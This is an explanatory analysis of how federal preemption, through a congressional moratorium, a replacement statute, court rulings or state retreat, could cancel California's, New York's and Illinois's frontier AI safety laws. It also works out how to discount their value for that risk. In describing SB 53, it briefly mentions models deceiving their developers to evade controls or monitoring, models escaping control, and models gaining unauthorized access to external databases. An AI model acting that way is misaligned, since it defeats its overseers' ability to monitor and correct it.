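# How far the threat of federal preemption should discount state AI safety laws

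## State AI safety laws and the ways federal action can cancel them

US states have done most of the country's regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) so far. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), counted nearly 1,200 state AI bills by July 2026, of which 150 had become law. Many of these cover particular uses of AI, such as chatbots. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead address the risk that the most capable models will help cause a catastrophe. They require the companies that build such models to publish how they manage that risk and to report serious incidents to the state.

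Congress has passed no comparable law, and since 2025 the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that year, and in December President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against them. Federal law overrides state law where they conflict, so a law that a governor signs today may be unenforceable in two years. Anyone estimating the value of such a law, such as a donor deciding what to fund or an advocate deciding where to work, has to discount it for that possibility. The size of the discount depends on what the law does and how federal action can undo it.

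### What the three laws require

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 aims first of all to produce evidence, because acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. AI companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies get some means of checking the companies' claims.

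SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer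 or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has a dangerous capability, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) from theft, and how it handles the risks of models it uses in-house. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report on release, in which a large developer summarizes its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. About every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from using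 its models internally.

SB 53 gets its force from holding large developers to their own published frameworks. A large developer that breaks its framework is liable to the same penalty as one that never published a framework, up to $1 million per violation. Promises that a company could once drop quietly therefore become obligations. The law sets no safety standard that a model must meet, and companies can respond by promising less. The law's value depends a good deal on whether they do.

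Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers only harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and certain cases of deception. A model's deception counts if it misleads its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ziosi notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. Such an intrusion, with nobody hurt and damage below $1 billion, would require a report only if the model had also deceived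 its developer in this way.

SB 53 does not require audits. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties, but the company need not let anyone check whether it follows the framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine. Whistleblower rules partly make up for these gaps. Employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks may take their concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, and a worker who suffers retaliation can sue.

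New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also had an audit clause, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with the legislature's agreement to amend it, objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). They aligned the act with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

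The amending act repealed the RAISE Act's original text, so an estimate based on accounts of the 2025 bill applies to a law that no longer exists. The two accounts of the change attribute it to the governor and the industry. On that evidence, the cut belongs in the RAISE Act's starting value and should not be counted as a loss to federal pressure.

As the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* now has it, the act uses California's thresholds and repeats its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The framework and the transparency report are nearly the same too, although a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The main differences lie in administration:

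- Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. A large developer must file a disclosure statement there, naming its main owners and its contacts, before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and it must pay a share of the office's costs.
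- The office can write rules, and these may add further reporting and publication duties. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power, so New York's law can grow without a new vote in the legislature.
- The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

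Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The act keeps the same definitions and thresholds. It takes the 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and penalties from New York, and the whistleblower protections, with some changes, from California. It also requires an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor with no financial stake in the developer, give the auditor access to its unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found no other US jurisdiction that requires this.

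The auditor checks whether the company has done what the statute and the company's own framework require, but has no duty to judge whether the framework is any good. Even so, the audit is the only point in the three laws where someone outside both the company and the government must look at the evidence. It is also the furthest from taking effect. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), some duties begin with the act on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A federal ban on such state laws in 2027 would remove the audit requirement before any company had undergone an audit.

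| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
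| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
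| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

The approach has support from people who are usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. Tam, in *United States*, adds Connecticut, whose narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

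The state laws overlap so heavily that they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A company that publishes a framework for California has done most of the work for New York, so if a court struck down only the RAISE Act, the public would still see nearly all the same documents. If SB 53 were struck down instead, the RAISE Act would matter far more. The overlap offers no protection against an act of Congress, which could remove all the laws at once.

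### How federal law displaces state law

Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes made under it, and treaties the supreme law of the land. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, judges must apply the federal one. The state law may stay on the books, but nobody can enforce it where the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. States can also preempt local rules, as California's SB 53 does by overriding any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

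Express preemption means that Congress has written into a statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airline prices, routes or services. Most of the argument in an express preemption case is about how broadly to interpret the statute's wording.

Under implied preemption, judges can find that federal law overrides a state law even though Congress has not explicitly said so. They may find a conflict because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. If a federal statute ordered developers to show incident reports only to one federal agency, no company could obey both that statute and SB 53. Judges may also find that federal regulation is so thorough that it occupies the field. Nuclear safety is the usual example, since a state can reject a new reactor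 because of its cost but cannot write its own radiation safety rules for it. Either finding requires a federal law, and CBS News, in *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, reported in November 2026 that no comprehensive federal framework for AI exists.

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since a state may set a higher wage but not a lower one. Federal law on medical devices works more like a ceiling, since a state generally cannot add different requirements for a device where the Food and Drug Administration has already set some. Politicians who ask for "a national standard" may mean either, but only a ceiling would cancel stricter state laws. Pritzker wants a floor. He has asked the incoming Democratic Congress for federal requirements on AI risk assessment and testing that build on the state laws without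 overriding them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a federal solution. Its state director, Megan Stokes, told reporters that conflicting state laws raise costs and hurt startups.

That complaint doesn't fit the frontier laws well. They share definitions, exempt companies that haven't trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Stokes was also talking about chatbots, education and therapy, where state rules differ more. But Congress may well address all of these areas in one bill, and a clause that members write with chatbot laws in mind can also preempt SB 53.

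Whether a federal AI statute cancels a state safety law will often depend on its savings clause, the part that lists the kinds of state law it leaves alone. ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, displaces state laws that relate to benefit plans but saves state laws that regulate insurance, which is why a state can still tell health insurers what to cover. The savings clause in an AI statute might include state laws on fraud or child safety but omit those on catastrophic risk.

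The California, New York and Illinois acts are all severable, so if one part is struck down the rest can stand, and each has a way to accept a federal rule in place of its own. California's SB 53 also expressly yields to federal preemption, though it would have to anyway. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company that declares it will follow the federal standard then satisfies the state's reporting section by doing so. New York has the same arrangement but requires copies of the reports. Illinois extends it to the whole act if the federal standard also requires independent audits. These clauses make a conflict between state and federal reporting rules less likely, and a state can withdraw its designation if the federal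 standard weakens.

The dormant commerce clause also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. For example, a state that lets its own wineries ship to customers' homes cannot forbid out-of-state wineries from doing the same.

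None of the three AI laws favors local companies, so a legal challenge would have to rest mainly on the burden they place on business in other states. The Civitas Institute, a think tank critical of state rules on AI development, argues that if California regulates the wrong models, people in every other state lose the innovations that would have followed. That may be true, but many rules in a state of California's size have similar effects, and judges would have to decide how much burden is too much. The RAISE Act is less vulnerable to this challenge than SB 53 because its text covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

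### What a president can do without Congress

A president cannot cancel a state law just by signing an order. Article VI does not mention presidential orders, and Article I gives the power to legislate to Congress. An executive order binds federal officials, but it has the force of law against others only where it rests on the Constitution or on a power Congress has delegated by statute. Federal agency regulations can also preempt state law, but only if a statute authorizes them. Without a comprehensive AI statute, an agency would have to find that authority in an older law written for another purpose.

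So Executive Order 14365 did not make SB 53 any less enforceable, and the act took effect on schedule a few weeks later. The president's warning also did little to deter other states. Six months after it, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that Illinois and others were "increasingly" passing the kind of law the president had warned against. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to set up internal oversight teams and use outside auditors, cannot displace state law either, because it is a voluntary pledge and preemption requires law.

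An executive order can still do a lot of harm to a state law. The president can direct the Justice Department to sue a state or join a company's suit. He can tell agencies to attach conditions to federal money, such as the roughly $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, so that a state has to weigh keeping its AI law against losing grants. He can also have agencies look for existing powers that might let them preempt state AI laws, and have his staff draft the bill he wants Congress to pass.

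California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An administration buying AI services could therefore include secrecy terms that a company could not keep while also reporting to the state, and SB 53 would not apply to that conflict, even without a vote in Congress or a ruling that the act is invalid. The company would still owe its framework and its reports on everything outside the conflict. The New York and Illinois acts have no equivalent clause.

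### The four routes

A state AI safety law can be lost in four ways.

1. Moratorium. Congress bans states, for a set number of years, from making or enforcing AI laws, and puts no federal rules in their place. The state's rules stop and nothing takes over from them.
2. Replacement statute. Congress displaces the state rules and imposes federal ones on the same matter. The loss may be total, partial or even negative, depending on whether the statute is a ceiling or a floor, what its savings clause covers, and how strong the federal rules are. Like a moratorium, it needs a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
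3. Court ruling. A judge blocks the law because some existing federal statute or regulation preempts it, or because it violates the Constitution, for instance under the dormant commerce clause. A company can bring such a case as easily as the Justice Department can, and the ruling may reach only one provision.
4. State retreat. The state drops, weakens or delays its law because of federal pressure or a lawsuit, before any court or statute requires it. An executive order works mainly through this route and through the courts, and a legislature that gives way to a threat against its grants may do so even where the threat would have failed in court.

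## Setting up the estimate

A 30% chance that federal action will override SB 53 should usually take less than 30% off the law's value. A ban may arrive after the law has had some of its effect, Congress may replace the law with federal rules, and a judge may block one provision and leave the rest in force. A better estimate takes four steps.

1. Value each provision as if no federal action came. Fix a horizon, such as five years, and count only what the provision adds to what companies would do anyway. Because the three frontier laws overlap, the value of one state's framework duty depends on whether the others stand.
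2. List the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them will happen, and give each a probability. "No loss" is on the list, and the probabilities add up to 100%.
3. Estimate the retained share of each provision in each outcome, meaning the fraction of its value that remains. The share is 1 if nothing happens. It exceeds 1 if Congress adopts a stronger version of the provision. Because of the overlap, it also exceeds 1 for the RAISE Act if a court strikes down only SB 53.
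4. For each provision, multiply each retained share by the probability of that outcome, add up the products, and multiply the sum by the provision's value. Then add up the provisions.

In symbols, with vᵢ for the value of provision i, pₖ for the probability of outcome k, and rᵢₖ for the share of provision i that remains in outcome k:

discounted value = Σᵢ vᵢ × (Σₖ pₖ × rᵢₖ)

preemption discount = 1 − (discounted value ÷ Σᵢ vᵢ)

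A hypothetical law requires published safety documents, worth 60 units, and an audit, worth 40. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of publication duty retained | Share of audit retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Replacement statute without audits | 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Moratorium | 10% | 0.2 | 0 |

The publication duty keeps 0.70 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 90% of its 60 units, or 54. The audit keeps 0.70 + 0.02 = 72% of its 40 units, or 28.8. The law is worth 82.8 units instead of 100, so the preemption discount is about 17%, although the chance of losing at least part of the law is 30%.

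The estimate should list two outcomes separately if they would leave different shares of a state law's effect intact or depend on different politics. A moratorium and a replacement statute differ in both ways. Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, which examines how Congress repeals laws, argues that sponsors of a new law can adjust its content and trade votes until they have a majority, while a repeal leaves fewer choices from the start. A moratorium resembles a repeal, though its sponsors can still bargain over its length and exceptions. A forecast that Congress will "do something on preemption" is therefore useful only if it is split into separate outcomes.

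Congress could also bar new state laws but leave existing ones in place. Senator John Boozman floated that compromise in a fight over state animal welfare laws, according to *Save our pigs*, a 2026 newsletter from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Under a similar deal on AI, SB 53 would have a retained share of 1, and a bill still in committee would have a retained share of 0.

### When the loss arrives

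Suppose there is a 25% chance that Congress will completely preempt a state law two years into a five-year horizon. If the law's value accrues evenly, 40% of it will have accrued by then, and preemption would remove the other 60%. The discount is therefore 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%, not 25%.

A law's value often doesn't accrue evenly. The Illinois audit duty, for example, begins only in January 2028. If the horizon runs for five years from January 2027 and a ban arrives in January 2029, the duty will have been in force for one of its four years. It loses three quarters of its value, so the same 25% chance of a ban now lowers its expected value by about 19%.

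The length of a ban matters only if the horizon extends beyond it. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would outlast a five-year horizon. Over twenty years, it would remove half the law's value, and the state could resume enforcement afterwards if it had kept the law on its books.

When nobody can predict the year of a loss, an estimator can use a yearly rate instead. Charity evaluators have had to choose such rates, or substitutes for them, when valuing campaigns for public health laws. *Shallow Report on Hypertension* (Tan, 2022), written for the research and grantmaking organization CEARCH, set an explicit rate to value lobbying for salt taxes. Few countries had such a tax and none had repealed it, which gave a reversal rate of zero. Tan thought that implausible, since food taxes are unpopular, and used taxes on sugary drinks instead. He divided the number of country-years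 in which a repeal occurred by the number in which a tax existed, and got 0.4% a year. The model applies that rate every year, along with 0.07% for nuclear annihilation and 0.1% for unforeseen causes.

A policy with a steady annual benefit and a 0.4% yearly chance of repeal loses only about 2% of its value over ten years. A 25% chance of loss within five years works out to 5.6% a year, fourteen times Tan's 0.4%. But Tan measured how often national governments abandon their own taxes, which no higher government is trying to cancel. His method of borrowing a rate from similar policies suits state AI laws better than his number does, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, far too short a time to yield a rate. A constant rate also fits poorly because the threat peaks when a particular bill reaches a vote.

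GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommended a $15 million grant in December 2021 for work on alcohol taxes and other restrictions in poorer countries. The main inputs it published for its estimate include no chance of repeal. Instead, it counted only ten years of benefits, an assumption it called "very uncertain and subjective", and it listed the right number of years as an open question. Stopping at ten years gives the same total as assuming a policy could last forever but has a 10% chance of ending each year, which is much higher than Tan's rate. If an estimate for an AI law borrows a horizon that is short because laws get repealed, adding a preemption discount counts part of the same risk twice.

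The choice of time horizon can easily affect an estimate much more than the choice of reversal rate. In a comment on Tan's *Deep Report on Hypertension* (2023), Vasco Grilo estimated that campaigns for sugary-drink taxes would keep less than 4% of their cost-effectiveness if one counted only the first ten years, and less than 1% if one counted only the first five. He raised this because advanced AI might transform the economy within a couple of decades. Tan replied that CEARCH was more skeptical about that. Frontier AI laws should be less sensitive to the horizon, since companies publish documents in the first year, while a salt tax prevents heart disease over decades. Still, an estimate of an AI law should state its horizon alongside its discount.

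*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, an appeal for the New York legislator's campaign for Congress, includes a calculation closer to AI law. As one commenter summarized it, $85,000 to $105,000 would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win would cut existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, by 0.02 percentage points. With only these two factors, any allowance for the reversal of his work has to be part of the 0.02, so a reader who disagrees about preemption can't adjust it separately.

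### Routes that overlap

Suppose a law has a 20% chance of being lost through Congress, 10% through the courts and 10% through state retreat, and that the three are independent. Its chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8%. Adding the three risks and subtracting from 100% gives 60%, which is too low because it counts some cases twice, such as those in which Congress bans a law that a court would have struck down anyway. The error is smaller when the probabilities are smaller. For chances of 5%, 2% and 2%, the sum is 9% and the true chance of loss is 8.8%.

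The estimate counts each possible future only under its most severe loss, so that overlapping routes become mutually exclusive outcomes. In the example, Congress accounts for its full 20%. The courts account for 10% of the remaining 80%, or 8%, and retreat accounts for 10% of the remaining 72%, or 7.2%. These three probabilities and the 64.8% chance of no loss go into the formula.

In practice, the routes to preemption aren't independent, because one president influences several of them through lawsuits, grant conditions and the power to sign or veto a preemption bill. The chances of each rise together if he pushes hard and fall together if he loses interest or strikes a deal.

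Links of this kind make the total chance of loss smaller than independence would suggest. Suppose that hard and soft federal pressure are equally likely. Under hard pressure, the chances of loss through Congress, the courts and retreat are 35%, 18% and 18%. Under soft pressure, they are 5%, 2% and 2%. The averages are still 20%, 10% and 10%, but the law now survives 67.5% of the time instead of 64.8%, because the losses tend to occur in the same futures and a state can lose a law only once. In the extreme case, where the courts and retreat defeat the law only when Congress would have done so too, the total chance of loss is 20%.

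Routes can also replace one another, which has the opposite effect. The pork industry, for example, fought state bans on selling meat from pigs kept in tight crates. It sued California and Massachusetts seven times, Coefficient Giving reports, and lost 5–4 in the Supreme Court in 2023. Within days, farm-state lawmakers promised to overturn the result by statute, and the reporter Davies noted that Senator Roger Marshall would reintroduce a bill that had stalled in the previous Congress. In 2026 the House passed a farm bill containing a similar measure. When a defeat in court sends the effort to Congress, state laws are lost to the courts in some futures and to Congress in others, so the total moves toward the full 40%.

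AI laws probably face both effects. The industry and the administration can shift from courts to Congress as easily as pork producers did, and the president's attitude affects both routes. Treating the routes as independent is a fair default, and the range from 20% to 40% shows how far wrong it could be. An estimator with a view on the administration's plans should include it by giving each scenario its own probabilities, as above.

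### The probability given that the law passes

The probabilities in step 2 have to be conditional on the law having passed. For SB 53 this takes no extra work, since any forecast of what Congress will do already reflects the act. For a bill still in a legislature, the estimator needs the chance of preemption if the bill becomes law, which may differ from today's forecast.

Passing a state law can provoke a federal response. Starting in 2002, nine states banned pig crates within their borders or agreed to phase them out. According to Coefficient Giving, the pork industry's push in Congress came after Massachusetts, in 2016, and California, in 2018, banned the sale of pork from crated pigs raised anywhere. The industry seems to have responded to those two laws because they affected producers in other states. Frontier AI laws have a similar reach, since a company trains one model and sells it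 everywhere.

The evidence from AI is thinner. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat* presents the executive order, issued eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as an attempt to get ahead of that law. The timing fits, but the order targeted state AI laws in general, and California had enacted SB 53 more than two months earlier. The administration might well have issued the same order if New York had done nothing.

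If a new law raises the chance of preemption, it also harms laws in other states. Say a new law is worth 10 units and the existing state laws are worth 30. Without the new law, there is a 20% chance that Congress will preempt them all, and with it the chance is 25%. The new law's expected value is then 7.5 units. But the extra five points of risk also lower the expected value of the existing laws by 1.5 units, so passing the new law adds 6. An estimate that used the 20% chance and ignored the other states would give 8.

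A law's passage can also be evidence that it will survive. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* studies why some presidential actions outlast a hostile successor. He argues that a selection effect may explain part of the pattern, because presidents act alone when the groups that want a policy are weak, and their successors then find the action easy to undo. But a policy can also strengthen its own supporters, and then it may survive. Applying this to states is only an analogy. A legislature that passes a strong AI bill over industry opposition has shown that the bill has powerful supporters, who may also help fight preemption in Washington. And once Illinois requires annual audits, auditing firms will have a reason to defend the requirement.

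Which effect is larger depends on the bill. A bill that copies California's definitions and duties gives Congress little new to react to. One that imposes binding safety standards is more likely to provoke a backlash, so the estimate for it should probably put the chance of preemption a few percentage points higher.

### When a single percentage is enough

A single discount for the whole law is exact when, in each outcome, every provision keeps the same share of its value. A moratorium that stops all of a law's duties on the same day comes close, provided those duties began together. A single discount is also good enough when no plausible figure would change the decision. GiveWell ran this kind of check on its alcohol grant by working out how much policy change would make the program worthwhile. For a state AI campaign, one can find the discount at which the campaign stops being worth its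 cost. If that discount is 60% and every reasonable estimate falls between 10% and 35%, there is little point in refining the estimate.

The value being discounted is often less certain than the discount. Tan's first report rated salt policy at about 300 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities, and the later one put it at about 30 times, after deeper research and with a wider set of policies. Changing the discount by five percentage points matters little compared with a tenfold revision like that.

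Estimating the discount for each provision separately is worth the extra work when someone has to choose what goes into a law or which part to defend. It also matters when the most likely loss is a replacement statute or a court ruling, since either can remove one duty and leave another. In the invented law above, the overall discount is 17%, but the discount is 10% for the publication duty and 28% for the audit. Suppose the sponsor could trade the audit, worth 40 units before any discount, for further publication duties worth 35 that face the same 10% discount as the existing ones. After discounting, the audit is worth 28.8 units and the new publication duties 31.5, so the sponsor should take the trade.

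## The chance of a ban with no federal rules in its place

A moratorium came within a few votes of passing in the summer of 2025. Republican leaders tried again that autumn and gave up without a vote. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House both times. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so the two attempts are a better guide to which votes a ban needs than to how likely one is to pass.

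### From a budget bill to a 99–1 vote

The ban began as a few lines in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The committee's Republican staff published the draft on May 11, 2025. As IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reported, the ban would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

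Before the bill reached the House floor, its drafters limited the ban to AI that had "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Members were voting on the whole tax and spending package, so the margin doesn't show how many of them wanted the ban.

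The Senate's budget rules made the next stage harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but this was a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such bills if they have no real connection to the budget. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that any senator can object to a provision on this ground, the presiding officer rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and waiving the ruling takes 60 votes.

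A flat ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal money. States would have to comply to receive funds from BEAD, the broadband program, to which the bill added $500 million (Inside Global Tech, *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). The parliamentarian cleared this version, then reopened her review because the wording seemed to put the whole program at risk. She then allowed the condition only if it applied to the new $500 million and not to the existing $42 billion (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025).

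Cruz still lacked votes in his own party. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and her state's ELVIS Act, which bars people from copying a musician's voice without permission. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would last five years and listed such laws as exempt. On Monday night she abandoned the deal and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, in proposing to delete the entire provision.

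The Senate adopted their amendment 99–1 on July 1. Cruz himself voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted against it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Senate then passed the bill 51–50, and the president signed it on July 4 without the ban.

### What the ban would have done to state laws

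The ban covered laws already in force as well as new ones. Its exceptions changed from draft to draft, and readers of the same draft disagreed about what those exceptions covered.

The House text, which the Transparency Coalition's guide reproduces, had two exceptions, one for provisions whose violation is a crime and one for laws that make it easier to adopt AI. Its drafters also meant to spare general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but they used "and" to join that condition to the one about adoption. Read literally, the text exempted a consumer protection law only if its main purpose was to make AI easier to adopt, which is true of hardly any such law.

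The Senate text dropped the exception for crimes. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) warned that the omission could have stopped Utah from enforcing a law that extends its definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise exempted laws against such material, along with laws on children's online safety and on a person's voice and likeness, but only where they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

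Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the burden test probably defeated the exemptions. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate by design. Supporters read the clause differently. The R Street Institute, a think tank whose analyst Adam Thierer first proposed a moratorium, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the list only clarified what the ban already exempted. Under either reading, these laws would have ended up in court, and Blackburn's support depended on them.

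| Kind of state law | House text, May 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn text, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws (SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then still bills) | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for five years |
| Broad AI statutes, such as Colorado's 2024 act, and rules for uses such as hiring | Blocked | Blocked |
| Limits on political deepfakes | Blocked unless the violation is a crime | Probably blocked |
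| Crimes involving AI-generated images of child abuse | Spared | Exempt if they pass the burden test |
| Voice and likeness laws, such as the ELVIS Act | Unclear | Exempt if they pass the burden test, which they might well fail |
| General laws on fraud or civil rights | Meant to be spared, but badly drafted | Exempt if they pass the burden test |
| Laws that make AI easier to adopt | Spared | Spared |

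No exception in either text fits a frontier law. SB 53 relies on civil fines, so the House exception for crimes would not have covered it, though a legislature might have avoided the ban by making violations criminal. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, thinks a court would also likely find that SB 53 is not a generally applicable law, because it imposes new requirements specifically on AI companies. When the ban failed, the RAISE Act had passed New York's legislature, and SB 53 and a similar Michigan bill were still pending. If the five-year version had become law in July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2030, and Governor Newsom might not have signed it.

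States may have been able to avoid the Senate version of the ban by refusing the $500 million, which is $10 million each if split evenly among 50 states. California could easily have done without that. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argued that the text most likely still applied to all $42.45 billion of BEAD funding, and that it let private companies as well as the federal government enforce the ban. A developer facing a fine could have pleaded the moratorium as a defense in court. An estimate of how much a similar ban would reduce a state law's value therefore needs a separate probability that the state can opt out and does.

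Some lawyers expected states to challenge the ban under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The argument is fairly strong for a state rule about how the state's own courts handle AI, but weaker for frontier AI laws, because the Airline Deregulation Act uses language similar to the ban's and courts enforce it against states.

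### Who stopped it

Democrats opposed the ban but could not remove it alone with 47 seats, so the decisive opposition came from Republicans. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* credits 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors with speaking out before the vote. Arkansas Gov. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. A letter from state legislators had 260 Republican and 259 Democratic signatures. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, compiled by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes unions, the National Conference of State Legislatures, and a coalition of more than 130 organizations concerned with children's safety and consumer protection.

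The conservative Heritage Foundation and the activist Mike Davis also opposed the ban. Davis called it "AI amnesty" for big technology companies on Steve Bannon's show. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that he also texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, despite pressure from the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Trump said nothing specific about the ban in public that summer.

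This coalition protected frontier laws almost by accident. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, whose author strongly opposed the ban, noted that hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk. The opponents talked about children, musicians, privacy and conservative speech. A better-drafted compromise could have satisfied many of them and still blocked every frontier law, so SB 53 is more vulnerable to preemption than the long list of opponents suggests.

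### What the 99–1 vote measured

The 99 Senate votes against preempting state AI laws are weak evidence that Congress will not do it. Two days earlier, Cruz was bargaining over the details of a ban he expected to pass, and the senators who would have voted for it had not all changed their minds by Tuesday morning.

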